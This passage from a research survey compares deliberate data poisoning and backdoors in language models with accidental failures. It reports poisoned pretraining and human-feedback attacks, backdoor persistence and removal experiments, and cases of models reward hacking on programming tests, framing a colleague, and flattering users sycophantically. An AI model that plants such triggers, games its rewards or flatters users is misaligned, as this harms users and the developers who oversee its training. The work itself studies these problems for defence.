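Larger models don't consistently retain more or less of the poisoning either. The larger agents were more likely to keep the harmful command, whereas the planted preferences in Graf and colleagues' experiment faded more in larger models. After training on instructions, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of its shift in preferences, but the two largest kept less than 15%. Planted preferences and planted commands may respond differently to later training. The models in both experiments are far smaller than those leading companies sell, so neither trend is a safe guide to a commercial system.

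The closest thing to a larger test is *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a set of English and French models whose developers planted harmless triggers for others to study. The largest model has 24 billion parameters and trained on trillions of tokens. Its triggers for switching from English to French or German worked about 99% of the time. But the developers used 25,600 poisoned samples for each trigger, about a hundred times as many as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The result shows that a backdoor can persist despite trillions of clean tokens, but it doesn't show how few poisoned samples would have been enough.

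### Ordinary rare facts

People who see poisoning as an old problem have a good reply to all this. A language model may be able to learn any rare, consistent pattern from a modest number of documents, whoever wrote them. If 250 websites copied the same wrong birth date for an obscure painter, more clean text about other subjects would not correct the date, even though nobody intended to mislead the model. If models do learn this way, Souly and colleagues' result reflects a difference between consistent patterns and random errors, and has little to do with attackers.

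One way to check is to count how many times an ordinary fact must appear in training before a model can recall it. Lu and Zhang did this in *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026), while studying whether less precise arithmetic slows learning. They wrote biographies of 20,000 invented people and mixed them into web text, with each person appearing between 1 and 256 times. Their models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% to 80% as appearances increased from about 10 to 100. Ordinary facts therefore seem to need fewer documents than the gibberish backdoor.

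Some models learn facts from even fewer appearances. *LMEnt* (2025) follows a one-billion-parameter model through pretraining and reports that it learned some facts that appeared only 1 to 10 times and forgot some that appeared more than 1,000 times. The paper counts a fact as learned if the model answers at least one question about it correctly, which is a generous standard. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that a fact's frequency strongly predicts recall, and that recall is roughly linear in the logarithm of frequency. There may be no natural threshold to compare with 250. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) takes this view and measures recall as a curve over the number of encounters instead of looking for the moment of learning.

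The comparison is fair as an order-of-magnitude check, but the experiments differ in several ways. Lu and Zhang tested recall of a single fact, using sentence openings that had appeared in training. Souly and colleagues' models had to produce gibberish after passages that had not appeared in training, which probably takes more examples. On the other hand, Lu and Zhang's models had only about 40 million parameters, and larger ones would probably need fewer appearances. The biographies also made up 7% of the text, so the models were trained on many examples of the format, even for people who appeared only once.

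More seriously, Lu and Zhang did not hold the number of appearances fixed while adding more web text. Their results show that a model can learn a fact from tens of appearances in a corpus of a billion tokens, but not whether the same number would be enough in a corpus twenty times as large. To compare natural patterns with backdoors properly, somebody would have to repeat Souly and colleagues' main experiment with harmless facts in place of the trigger.

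The existing experiments give the reply some support on the mechanism test. Lu and Zhang inserted false biographies into web text in chosen numbers, and Souly and colleagues inserted their poison the same way. Training treats both kinds of document the same, so it would be surprising if the model needed a special process to learn the harmful ones.

The resulting behaviour may still work differently inside the model. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines the French trigger in an 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model. Classifiers trained to recognise which language the model was processing failed to detect the trigger's signal in the middle layers, so a developer looking there for signs of French would miss it. The German trigger gave results too noisy to interpret, perhaps because the model knew too little German, which would fit the idea that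 a trigger must connect to an ability the model already has. However, the experiment did not include an equally rare accidental association for comparison, so neither finding distinguishes planted patterns from natural ones.

An attacker can plant documents that no others contradict, which is less likely to happen by accident. The painter's correct birth date probably appears somewhere in the training text, and every copy of it makes the model less likely to learn the wrong one. An attacker can choose a phrase that nobody else uses, so that it appears only in his documents.

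## Experiments with corrupted human feedback and gamed rewards

Pretraining teaches a language model what people write, but not which of its answers they would want. Developers therefore also train it on judgements of its answers by paid annotators and sometimes ordinary users. Someone who supplies false judgements is in the same position as the tenant with the approval button. But a model can also go wrong when every judgement is honest, if it learns to give a kind of answer that people rate too highly.

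### From judgements to behaviour

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Rando and Tramèr (2023) divide into four stages in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*.

1. The developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on example conversations, so that it answers in roughly the right form.
2. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one.
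3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give the chosen answer a higher score than the rejected one.
4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the language model towards answers with high scores.

Nobody has to read the answers in the last stage, so the developer can train on far more of them than annotators could judge. But any mistake in the reward model affects all of that training.

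Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, give a common formula for the third stage. If *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*) are the scores of two answers, the reward model predicts that a person will choose *a* with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)))).

Suppose 100 people compare a plain answer with a flattering one, and 60 choose the plain one. The scores that best fit these votes put the plain answer ahead by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If an attacker adds 21 votes for the flattering answer, it leads by 61 votes to 60, and its score is higher by about 0.02. The attacker has raised the flattering answer's share of the vote only from 40% to just over 50%, but in the fourth stage a language model that simply maximises the score will learn to give that answer every time.

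The 21 extra votes would have had the same effect if they had come from careless annotators or from people who honestly enjoy flattery. Poisoning differs from ordinary reward hacking in that an outsider deliberately creates the flaw the learner exploits. Baumgärtner and colleagues describe reward hacking as finding shortcuts in the reward model, and write that in their attack the shortcut is "added intentionally by an adversary".

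### Annotators and suppliers of data

The attacker in Rando and Tramèr's experiment is an annotator who writes prompts and marks the better of two answers, but can't write the answers. He puts a trigger word in some of his prompts and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. He wants a model that refuses harmful requests from everyone except people who know the trigger. Rando and Tramèr simulated this attacker by altering part of a public set of about 42,500 comparisons, and trained Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

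The reward model was easy to corrupt. The smaller version normally scored the safer answer higher in 73% of test pairs. After the researchers altered 212 of the training comparisons (0.5%), that fell to 42.5% when the trigger was present. Accuracy without the trigger stayed at about 74%, so an ordinary test would have missed the attack.

The language model was harder to corrupt. The backdoor appeared only when the attacker controlled about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, and Rando and Tramèr think controlling that many may be impractical. They suggest that the method resists poisoning because it already has to work with annotators who often disagree. If so, making training tolerate ordinary disagreement also gives some protection against deliberate poisoning.

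The protection weakened with more training. With 3% of the comparisons altered, the attack failed after one pass through the prompts but worked after two, though less well than at 5%. It also worked at 3% when the attacker poisoned only prompts about murder, but the backdoor then had little effect on other harmful topics. Rando and Tramèr infer from the two-pass result that the share of poisoned prompts matters more than the number the model is trained on. Their experiment cannot really settle this, because they always used the same set of comparisons. Souly and colleagues could separate share from number in pretraining because they varied the amount of clean text.

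Altering only the most harmful conversations corrupted the reward model about as well as altering a random selection. In the label-flipping attacks on support vector machines, by contrast, choosing the right examples reduced the number needed. Perhaps the choice mattered less here because no honest comparison contained the trigger.

Baumgärtner and colleagues gave their attacker more control by letting him write the answers as well as the labels in the comparisons he adds to a public data set. He uses no trigger, and wants the model to mention a chosen company or group, such as Pfizer or refugees, favourably or unfavourably. The researchers added 3,500 comparisons to a set of 349,000 from Reddit (1%), and 2,000 to a second set of 44,000 (4.6%). The attacker's answers also made up 5.1% and 2.3% of the examples for the first stage of training.

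For the last stage, Baumgärtner and colleagues used a simple procedure called best-of-N. The language model writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer retrains the language model on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. They counted the attack as a success if the mentions the attacker wanted became more frequent from round to round and reached at least 10% of answers. After three rounds, it had succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of data set, target and sentiment. In 10 of the 12 combinations with a favourable sentiment, these mentions appeared in at least 95% of answers, so the model was praising the target even in reply to unrelated prompts. Unfavourable mentions were harder to produce, and in five combinations they stayed at 3% or below.

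An attacker who controlled a few per cent of the data could thus change nearly all of the answers without doing anything between rounds. The developer's own optimisation amplified the flaw, as it does in reward hacking.

Baumgärtner and colleagues also tried scoring the poisoned language model's answers with a clean reward model. The reward model picked few answers that mentioned the target until most of the available answers did. They therefore suggest taking the example answers and the comparisons from different sources. That should also help against accidents, such as one source over-representing a brand, but it works against an attacker only if he can't reach both sources.

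Later attacks have needed to corrupt smaller shares of the training data. *SAFER* (2025) summarises one that planted backdoors by poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons and another that changed a model's behaviour by flipping 0.3% of the labels. The first used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The attacks' aims and training methods vary too much for these figures to give a general threshold.

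### Ordinary users

Unlike annotators and data suppliers, ordinary users have no official role in training. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, asked what a user could do with only a chat window and the buttons for rating an answer. Because the model writes every answer, the user has to prompt it in a way that sometimes produces the wanted falsehood, then approve the falsehood when it appears. If the developer later trains on these conversations, the model may repeat the falsehood when asked ordinary questions on the same subject.

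In the main experiment, Hillel and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 rated examples, 10% of them supplied by an attacker. The attacker wanted the model to accept claims about an animal that does not exist. On multiple-choice questions, the model chose the false claim 5% of the time before the attack and up to 65% afterwards. Its score on a general test of knowledge hardly changed.

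The attack was much weaker when the model wrote its own answers. With data sets of up to 5,000 examples, of which up to 40% were poisoned, the model went back to its original answers about the invented animal. Even when the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 examples, only 16% of the open-ended answers contained the falsehood. It was easier to make the model write insecure code. With the usual 10% of examples poisoned, 60% of its solutions to open-ended programming tasks skipped a security check. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has than to overturn what it has learned.

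They also ran a version in which the attacker could add any examples he wanted directly to the training set. With the same 10% share, the model gave the false claim in 93% of open answers. So the developer's choice of who can write what may matter as much as the share of bad feedback. Describing the attack as noisy labels would make this hard to see, because that description covers only the final data.

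The training method seems to matter too. Most of these results come from a method that learns from single approvals and disapprovals. When Hillel and colleagues switched to DPO, they reported much lower rates, 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% in open answers, though they call the effects comparable.

#### Does honest feedback dilute the poison?

Hillel and colleagues also ran an experiment with false financial news, in which they varied the amounts of poisoned and honest feedback. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 honest ones, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, up from 34% before the attack. They conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. The high starting rate makes the increase less impressive, and the test used multiple-choice questions, but the finding agrees with the results on pretraining backdoors.

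Theory appears to contradict it. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, cite a proof by Nika and colleagues that the number of comparisons an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the data set. Yang and colleagues study an attacker who can only flip existing labels, and their analysis helps explain the difference.

They consider DPO with a simple model that scores each answer from a list of features. Training adjusts the model's parameters until the pulls from all the comparisons balance. In mathematical terms, it ends where the gradient of the training loss is zero. The attacker wants it to end at a target of his choosing. At that target, the honest data still exert a pull, a vector *g*, which the flipped labels have to cancel. Yang and colleagues prove that flipping a given label always changes the gradient by the same vector,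 whatever the model has learned so far, and that this vector is never longer than 2β, where β is a setting of the training method. The attacker therefore needs at least

‖*g*‖/(2β)

flips, where ‖*g*‖ is the length of *g*.

In the flattery example, the pull of the honest data corresponds to the plain answer's lead of 20 votes. If ten times as many people compare the same two answers and vote in the same proportions, the lead grows to 200, and the attacker needs 201 extra votes instead of 21. But a thousand votes on whether a recipe should include salt would not change the lead. Likewise, in Yang and colleagues' model, comparisons whose features are unrelated to the attacker's aim do not add to the pull he has to overcome.

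Hillel and colleagues took their honest feedback from general conversations, and they suggest that most of it was irrelevant to the false headlines. That would explain why so much of it diluted the poison so little. Similarly, in the pretraining experiments, clean text diluted general damage much more than it diluted a narrow planted pattern. The formula does not depend on motive, so a narrow accidental bias would be just as hard to dilute.

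### Harm from honest ratings

OpenAI had a problem with user ratings in April 2025, apparently without any attacker. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

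The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2025), says that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial, but may together have made the model more sycophantic. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's further explanation that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI presented this as an early assessment. Since OpenAI changed several things at once, its account cannot show how much of the harm came from the ratings.

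If the explanation is right, this was reward hacking. Users honestly reported which answers they liked, and the model learned to produce more of them, but those answers were not quite what OpenAI wanted. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* similarly describes sycophancy as tailoring answers to quirks in the people who judge them. The same quirks affected OpenAI's own checks. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers found the model slightly "off", but OpenAI released it after users rated it well in a trial comparison with the old version.

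The attacker in Hillel and colleagues' experiment would use the same buttons, so giving user ratings less weight should help against both problems. Other remedies work for only one of them. OpenAI could look for accounts that keep approving strange claims, which might catch the attacker but would not have prevented the April update, because the users who approved of flattery were doing nothing wrong. A test for sycophancy would have been useful in April, but it would not detect a false claim about an invented animal.

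OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would let more users test models and give direct feedback before release. More testers are likely to notice more accidental faults, but this change could also help an attacker. If a developer also trains on the testers' reports, each new tester is another person who could supply false feedback.

### When bad training spreads

Flattery is close to what the reward signal encouraged, but some models have misbehaved in ways that their training never rewarded. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to behave badly in unrelated tests. The programming tasks came from the environments Anthropic uses to train its commercial models.

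*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters, because Anthropic's models and training tasks are private. The models trained on programming problems with three loopholes, each of which let a model collect the reward without solving the problem. In one version, the instructions described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them, but all four models still learned to cheat in most runs.

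In another version, the researchers wrote about 70,000 artificial documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that described the loopholes. They trained the models on these first and left the loopholes out of the instructions. Both models from the Olmo family then learned to cheat, but the two from OpenAI's open GPT-OSS family did not.

The cheating did not reliably lead to other misbehaviour. Golechha and colleagues averaged each model's rate of misaligned behaviour over six tests. One run of the smaller Olmo model averaged 12.8%, but it framed a colleague 65% of the time in one test and averaged only about 2.4% on the other five. They also trained control models on the same tasks with the loopholes closed. The larger Olmo model was clearly more misaligned than its control, but the result for the smaller one was less certain because its control had also become slightly more misaligned.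 In a version that combined the documents with the instructions, the largest GPT-OSS model became less misaligned.

Reward hacking can therefore lead to wider misbehaviour in models outside Anthropic, but it doesn't always. The experiment cannot show why its results differ from Anthropic's, because the models, the earlier training and the tasks were all different.

An outsider who published the artificial documents to teach a model the loopholes would have poisoned the training data without touching the reward, though the model would still have done the hacking. Programmers who complained online about the same faulty tests could have produced similar documents by accident, and Golechha and colleagues think that text about reward hacking may already be in pretraining data. The documents alone made two of the four models more misaligned, before any training on rewards. Anthropic had found no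 such effect. But the four models saw these documents without any ordinary text mixed in, so the result is little evidence of what a few of them could do in a large corpus.

#### Narrow data, broad effects

In earlier experiments, researchers put the bad behaviour directly into the training data. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that a model fine-tuned on narrow bad data could misbehave on subjects the data did not cover, an effect now called emergent misalignment. Taylor and colleagues (2025) came closer to Anthropic's study by fine-tuning models on examples of reward hacking in harmless tasks, such as writing poetry. *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference*, an essay on an internet forum, reports that those models then fantasised about dictatorships and encouraged harmful acts.

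In all three cases, a model trained on bad behaviour in one area also behaved badly in others. In the fine-tuning experiments, people chose the bad examples, whereas Anthropic's models produced their own through trial and error and were rewarded for them. An attacker could slip a narrow set of bad examples into a fine-tuning set, and a careless contractor could add them by accident.

It is less clear whether fine-tuning and reward hacking change a model by the same process. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared models' internal activity before and after narrow fine-tuning. The changes on prompts like those in training overlapped moderately or strongly with the changes on unrelated test questions, which suggests that fine-tuning had altered something general. The researchers could also predict some of the later misalignment from the model's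 activity before fine-tuning, so the result depends on the model as well as the data. Testing for a shared mechanism would require the same comparison in models that had discovered reward hacks by themselves.

The forum essay argues that the mechanism is shared. It proposes that a model trained on cheating infers what sort of character would cheat, and then plays that character elsewhere. The main evidence is a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds an instruction during training that tells the model openly about the bad behaviour. Anthropic found that this could stop the behaviour from spreading. A plausible interpretation is that the model learns the behaviour as specific to the exercise, and so is less likely to treat it as part of a general character. However, the success of a remedy is only indirect evidence about how the problem arises.

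Inoculation prompting also depends on knowing where the bad behaviour is. A developer who finds a loophole in a programming task can add the instruction to that task until she fixes the loophole. If an outsider has slipped bad examples into her data, she doesn't know which examples need the instruction, and if she did, she could delete them. An accidental loophole that she hasn't found causes the same difficulty, but nobody is trying to hide it from her.

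### The learner as adversary

These experiments also give some support to the reverse of the special-case claim, that reward hacking is a form of attack. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues for this view. Many proposals for aligning a system use a second learned system to train or check it, such as the reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Training pushes the language model towards whatever answers the reward model scores highly, even those it scores highly by mistake. This gives the language model an incentive to exploit the reward model, which FAR.AI thinks explains why reward hacking is so common.

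The argument depends on the helper being exploitable. FAR.AI's best example is KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Researchers trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of their games by exploiting weaknesses. A reward model is unlikely to be more robust than a program designed to withstand opponents. The adversary does not have to be clever or have a plan. FAR.AI says it may be just the routine procedure that adjusts a model's parameters.

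Accepting this would not make reward hacking a form of poisoning. A language model that finds answers its reward model overrates is exploiting a reward model that has already been trained, which is closer to evasion. The case is less clear if the developer keeps collecting judgements of the new answers and retraining the reward model on them, because the language model then influences the training data, though people still supply the labels. Amodei and colleagues had counted a reward model's weakness to adversarial inputs as a kind of reward hacking, so reward hacking and evasion can each be treated as a special case of the other, depending on which is defined first.

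Poisoning most resembles reward gaming in its dependence on how hard a model is trained on the reward. Baumgärtner and colleagues' poisoned models mentioned the target more often with each round of training, and Rando and Tramèr's attack needed a second pass at a 3% poisoning rate. Training less hard on a doubtful reward should therefore reduce both problems, but it is unclear how much restraint is enough. Golechha and colleagues penalized models for moving too far from the original model, and in most runs the model still learned to cheat.

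An outside attacker needs a specific result, whereas training will exploit any loophole that increases reward. The attacker in Baumgärtner and colleagues' experiments wanted the model to express particular opinions about particular targets, and he failed in 6 of 24 combinations even though the developer's optimisation was working in his favour. If an engineer closes one loophole, the model may therefore learn to use another, but an attacker may have to give up if no other loophole produces the result he wants.

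Someone who poisons the training also has different access from the learner. The learner can only write answers, whereas an annotator can write prompts and choose labels, and a data supplier may control all three. A developer can limit how many ratings she accepts from one account or refuse data from strangers, but she can't stop the learner from writing answers, because it needs to write them to train.

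Finally, an outsider can adjust to any check he hears about, even if its results have no effect on the learner's reward. The learner adapts to a check only if the check affects its training, so FAR.AI expects less trouble from tools that developers use only to evaluate a system. Such tools can still influence training indirectly, for instance when developers abandon runs that fail, and a future system that understood the test might try to pass it by deception.

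Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose planning audits of feedback as a game in which the developer commits to a policy and the attacker chooses what to corrupt after learning something about it. Fixed filters encourage attackers to stay just below the threshold, so they recommend some randomness in the audits. The attacker in their model can also represent the worst accidental failure, so the same mathematics is useful for both poisoning and accidents. They have not yet tested the proposal on real feedback.

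The best policy still depends on whether the bad ratings are careless or deliberate. Suppose ten people rate answers, and an engineer has time to check two of them each week. If she checks them in a fixed order, she will reach any careless rater within five weeks, but an attacker who knows the order can rate honestly in the week of his check and never be caught. If she picks two at random every week, she has a 67% chance of checking any given rater within five weeks and an 89% chance within ten. Random checks are therefore worse than the fixed order for finding a careless rater, but much better for finding the attacker.

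## Experiments on whether remedies for accidents stop attackers

The attacker can avoid the fixed order of checks because he knows it. Developers have other remedies for bad data and bad behaviour, such as filtering the training set or training the model further, many of them designed for accidents. Researchers have tested several of these remedies on poisoned systems, sometimes against an attacker who knew which one to expect.

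### Filtering out odd examples

Developers often clean a data set by removing the examples that look strangest, such as a nine-hour delivery in the delivery robot's log. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested whether such filters also remove poison. They trained simple classifiers on tasks with two classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, and let an attacker add up to 3% more examples. The developer then used one of five filters to discard the most unusual 5% of each class. Two of the filters measure how far an example is from the centre of its class. The other three pick out examples that a first model fits badly, that depart from the main patterns in the data, or that have no close neighbours.

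None of the older attacks tested got past the five filters. New attacks designed to pass all five raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on a set of Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on film reviews.

If a faulty terminal writes one false entry, there is probably nothing similar nearby, and the neighbour filter removes it. If the tenant adds several false entries that resemble each other, each has close neighbours and none looks unusual. Filters that use the centre of a class are harder to fool this way, because a few entries hardly move the centre. But an attacker who can work out the filter's cut-off can stay just inside it. If the engineer discards every delivery time more than ten minutes from the average, random typing errors will often fall outside that range, and the rest will partly cancel out. The tenant, however, can make every false time nine minutes too long. Koh and colleagues conclude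 that anomaly detectors suit errors that arise independently, whereas an attacker can coordinate his.

The filter still limits the damage. If the tenant supplies 3% of the entries, each nine minutes too long, the average rises by only about 16 seconds. Like a penalty for side effects, the filter can hinder an attacker even if nobody designed it to. On one set of images, handwritten 1s and 7s, the attack that Koh and colleagues tried hardly raised the error rate. They cite a suggestion that how well such attacks work depends on the number of features and how far apart the classes are. Their attacker also knew a great deal, including the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure.

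Accidental errors can also resemble each other. A stuck sensor may record the same false time a hundred times, and those entries would pass the neighbour filter. The engineer can then add a check for repeated values, and the sensor will not change its output to evade the check, as an attacker might.

Another remedy for accidents does nearly the opposite of filtering. Liu and colleagues describe Just-Train-Twice, a method for classifiers that do badly on difficult cases. The developer trains a simple model, notes which examples it gets wrong, and gives those examples more weight when training the final model. This helps if the examples are rare but correctly labelled, such as waterbirds photographed in a wood. But a simple model would presumably also get many falsely labelled examples wrong, so the method could give more weight to the poison that a filter would have removed. It would give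 more weight to careless labelling mistakes too. To choose between the two remedies, the developer needs to know whether the unusual examples are labelled correctly.

#### Poison that does not look odd

Filtering is even less useful when no single example looks suspicious. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) made training sets that appeared only to teach a model to give short answers, but also gave it a preference for a chosen target, such as the United Kingdom. They tried 11 defences that work on the data, and none reliably stopped the attack. One defence had a language model with a full description of the attack look for poisoned examples, and another had a model rewrite every answer. A classifier they trained on known poisoned examples sorted examples into one clean and four poisoned categories with only about 30% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing.

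In most of these experiments the whole training set was poisoned, as it would be if a developer got all her examples from one malicious supplier. Smaller tests suggest that clean data can dilute this attack. The attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 as with 4,000 out of 10,000, so the share of poisoned examples mattered more than the number. Mixing data from several suppliers should therefore help, and should help just as much against an accidental bias in one supplier's data.

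### Further training

When a model gives harmful answers by accident, its developers can train it on better ones. This works best if they have seen the failure and can write examples that correct it, but they usually haven't seen the behaviour that a backdoor triggers. Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that planted behaviours could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training may even teach a model to recognise the backdoor's trigger better without removing the behaviour, according to a summary in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026).

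Some backdoors are less persistent. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments on Llama-2-chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo in which backdoors with short triggers almost stopped working after one round of renewed safety training. Backdoors with longer triggers still worked after several rounds, but according to the survey, such long triggers may not look natural in real use.

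Huang and colleagues tested a two-step remedy that does not require the developer to know the trigger. They used an 8-billion-parameter model that works with tools such as email and banking software. An attacker had trained the model to do something harmful, such as transfer money, when a trigger appeared, such as a particular range of internet addresses. The developer had the finished model but none of the poisoned examples.

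1. She plants a second backdoor of her own, with a trigger and a response that she knows.
2. She trains the model to behave normally when it meets her trigger, in the hope that this removes the attacker's backdoor as well.

Across 115 experiments, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. About 15% remained intact, and the rest were weaker or had changed so that the attacker's trigger produced the developer's response. The second step removed almost all the backdoors that remained. After it, the original trigger worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

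Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, report the same kind of transfer in three model families whose backdoors came from pretraining or continued pretraining. Training a model to ignore one trigger could also suppress others not included in that training. This is more encouraging than the 2024 result. Developers could use this training routinely, without first proving an attack.

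The remedy is less certain to work against an attacker who prepares for it. When Huang and colleagues planted up to four backdoors in the same model, the first step erased only about 36% of them, although the second step cleared most of the rest. They also found traces of the old trigger in the middle layers of a cleaned model that behaved normally. They did not design their backdoors to survive this treatment, but they cite work by others on backdoors built to last through several rounds of fine-tuning.

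Some other removal methods assume more knowledge than a developer is likely to have. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) compares its method with several rivals. One rival trains the model on ordinary examples with the trigger added to each prompt, so the developer has to know the trigger. Another compares the backdoored model with a clean version, which the developer may not have.

### Natural triggers

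The two-step remedy might also remove harmful habits that a model picked up by accident, if the model stores them in a similar way to planted ones. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, give reasons to think that planted and accidental triggers have a lot in common.

Ordinary data can produce something very like a backdoor without an attacker. A classifier trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, can mislabel other objects as tennis balls if somebody adds a small tennis ball to the picture. Khaddaj and colleagues cite a similar finding for antlers, which make a classifier more likely to label other animals as deer.

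The researchers also planted a trigger that resembled a natural feature. They added hats to some of the training pictures of cats and left the labels, which were all correct, unchanged. The trained classifier then tended to label any picture with a hat as a cat. An untampered dataset could plausibly include some cats in hats. The researchers argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, no method can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature.

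Existing defences rely on assumptions that can each fail. Some rely on poisoned examples forming a separate group inside the model, but an attacker who knows this can make them blend in. Others rely on the trigger being small, but an attacker can use a larger one, such as a hat. A third kind relies on poisoned examples not improving accuracy on clean ones, but they might if their labels are correct.

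Khaddaj and colleagues prefer to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let *g*(*k*) be the model's average output on examples with some feature when the training set contains *k* such examples. For instance, it could measure how confidently the model gives the label in the data. The strength of the feature at *k* is

*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*),

the effect of one more example. To illustrate this, they put a small red square on 1% of a set of training pictures, changed the labels, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the set. They could then compare models that had seen different numbers of red squares. In practice their defence uses an approximation to find the strongest feature, and removes the examples that contain it.

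If a natural feature turned out to be stronger than the planted one, it would also be a more effective trigger, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason why a defence should then prefer to find the planted one. That is reasonable if the developer only wants to know how somebody could manipulate her model. But she also has to decide what to do about the feature, which depends on whether an attacker planted it, and she cannot tell that from the pictures. Pictures of a rare breed of dog can have a strong effect because the model learns something useful from each one, so deleting them would make the model worse. If an attacker added the cats in hats, she would want to delete those pictures and inspect everything else he had supplied.

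This strongly supports the special-case view under the mechanism test, at least for classifiers. It also explains why the remedy and responsibility tests can give different answers. A developer can study a feature's effect without knowing where the feature came from, but she needs to know that to choose a response.

Backdoors are harder to detect in language models because these models contain so many harmless rules. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a forum essay, gives the example of a model that answers in Spanish when the prompt begins with an instruction to do so. The instruction changes the model's behaviour much as a trigger would, but nobody minds it. The essay argues that a search for arbitrary backdoors will produce many false alarms, and that the defender has to know what the attacker wants.

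*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) also gives evidence against treating all backdoors as natural features. It considers a malicious trainer who uses cryptography to hide a backdoor. Exploiting this backdoor requires a secret key, whereas anybody might find and exploit a natural weakness. The backdoor also needs much smaller changes to the input. For an input made of *d* numbers, the change is on the order of *d*^ε for some small ε, compared with √*d* for natural weaknesses. With a million numbers and ε = 0.1, that is about 4 instead of 1,000. This attacker trains the model himself, so he is outside the definition of poisoning used here, but his backdoor is unlikely to arise by accident.

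### Voting among separate models

Some defences were designed for poisoning from the start. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits how much influence any one training example can have, so poisoned examples do not have to be identified.

1. She divides the training set into 100 separate parts. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part according to its contents alone.
2. She trains one model on each part.
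3. When a new picture arrives, all 100 models vote on its label, and the label with the most votes wins.

An added example goes into only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 70 models vote for "cat" and 30 for "dog", switching 19 votes leaves "cat" ahead by 51 to 49, so adding 19 examples cannot change the result. Switching 20 votes creates a tie, and the outcome then depends on the tie-breaking rule. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes the example from one part and may add the new version to another, so the same result is guaranteed against only 9 alterations.

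This guarantee applies to each picture separately, which makes it more useful against backdoors than a limit on average error. If the unpoisoned models would have labelled a picture with a red square correctly by 70 votes to 30, 19 poisoned examples cannot change the winning label.

The drawback is that each model has less to learn from. Levine and Feizi tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten categories. They also tested a version for attackers who can change labels but not pictures. In that version, every model can learn from all the pictures, and only the labels are divided into parts. In the table, "changes survived" means the number of changes after which at least half of the test pictures are certain to still get the correct label.

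| Number of models | Accuracy if any example may be false | Changes survived | Accuracy if only labels may be false | Label changes survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70% | 9 | 91% | 25 |
| 250 | 56% | 5 | 90% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 45% | none | 89% | 392 |

With 1,000 models, each learns from about 50 labelled pictures. If the developer knows that the pictures are genuine, she gets 89% accuracy and strong protection. Without that knowledge, fewer than half of the answers are correct, even when there is no attack. The improvement depends on knowing what the attacker could tamper with, which she can't learn from the pictures.

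The method looks impractical for large language models. Even a unanimous vote among *k* models can withstand at most *k*/2 inserted documents, so surviving the 250 used in the gibberish experiments would take more than 500 models, each trained on less than 0.2% of the text. The vote would also remove many true facts, because a fact that appears in only ten documents can reach at most ten of the models, and the others would outvote them. Khaddaj and colleagues make a similar criticism for image classifiers, which need many features that appear in only a few examples.

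Training separate models on different parts of the training set works just as well against a few accidental errors as against a few planted ones, but it does not help with a common accidental bias. If most of the waterbirds in the training set have water behind them, the same is probably true in every part, and all the models will learn to rely on the water.

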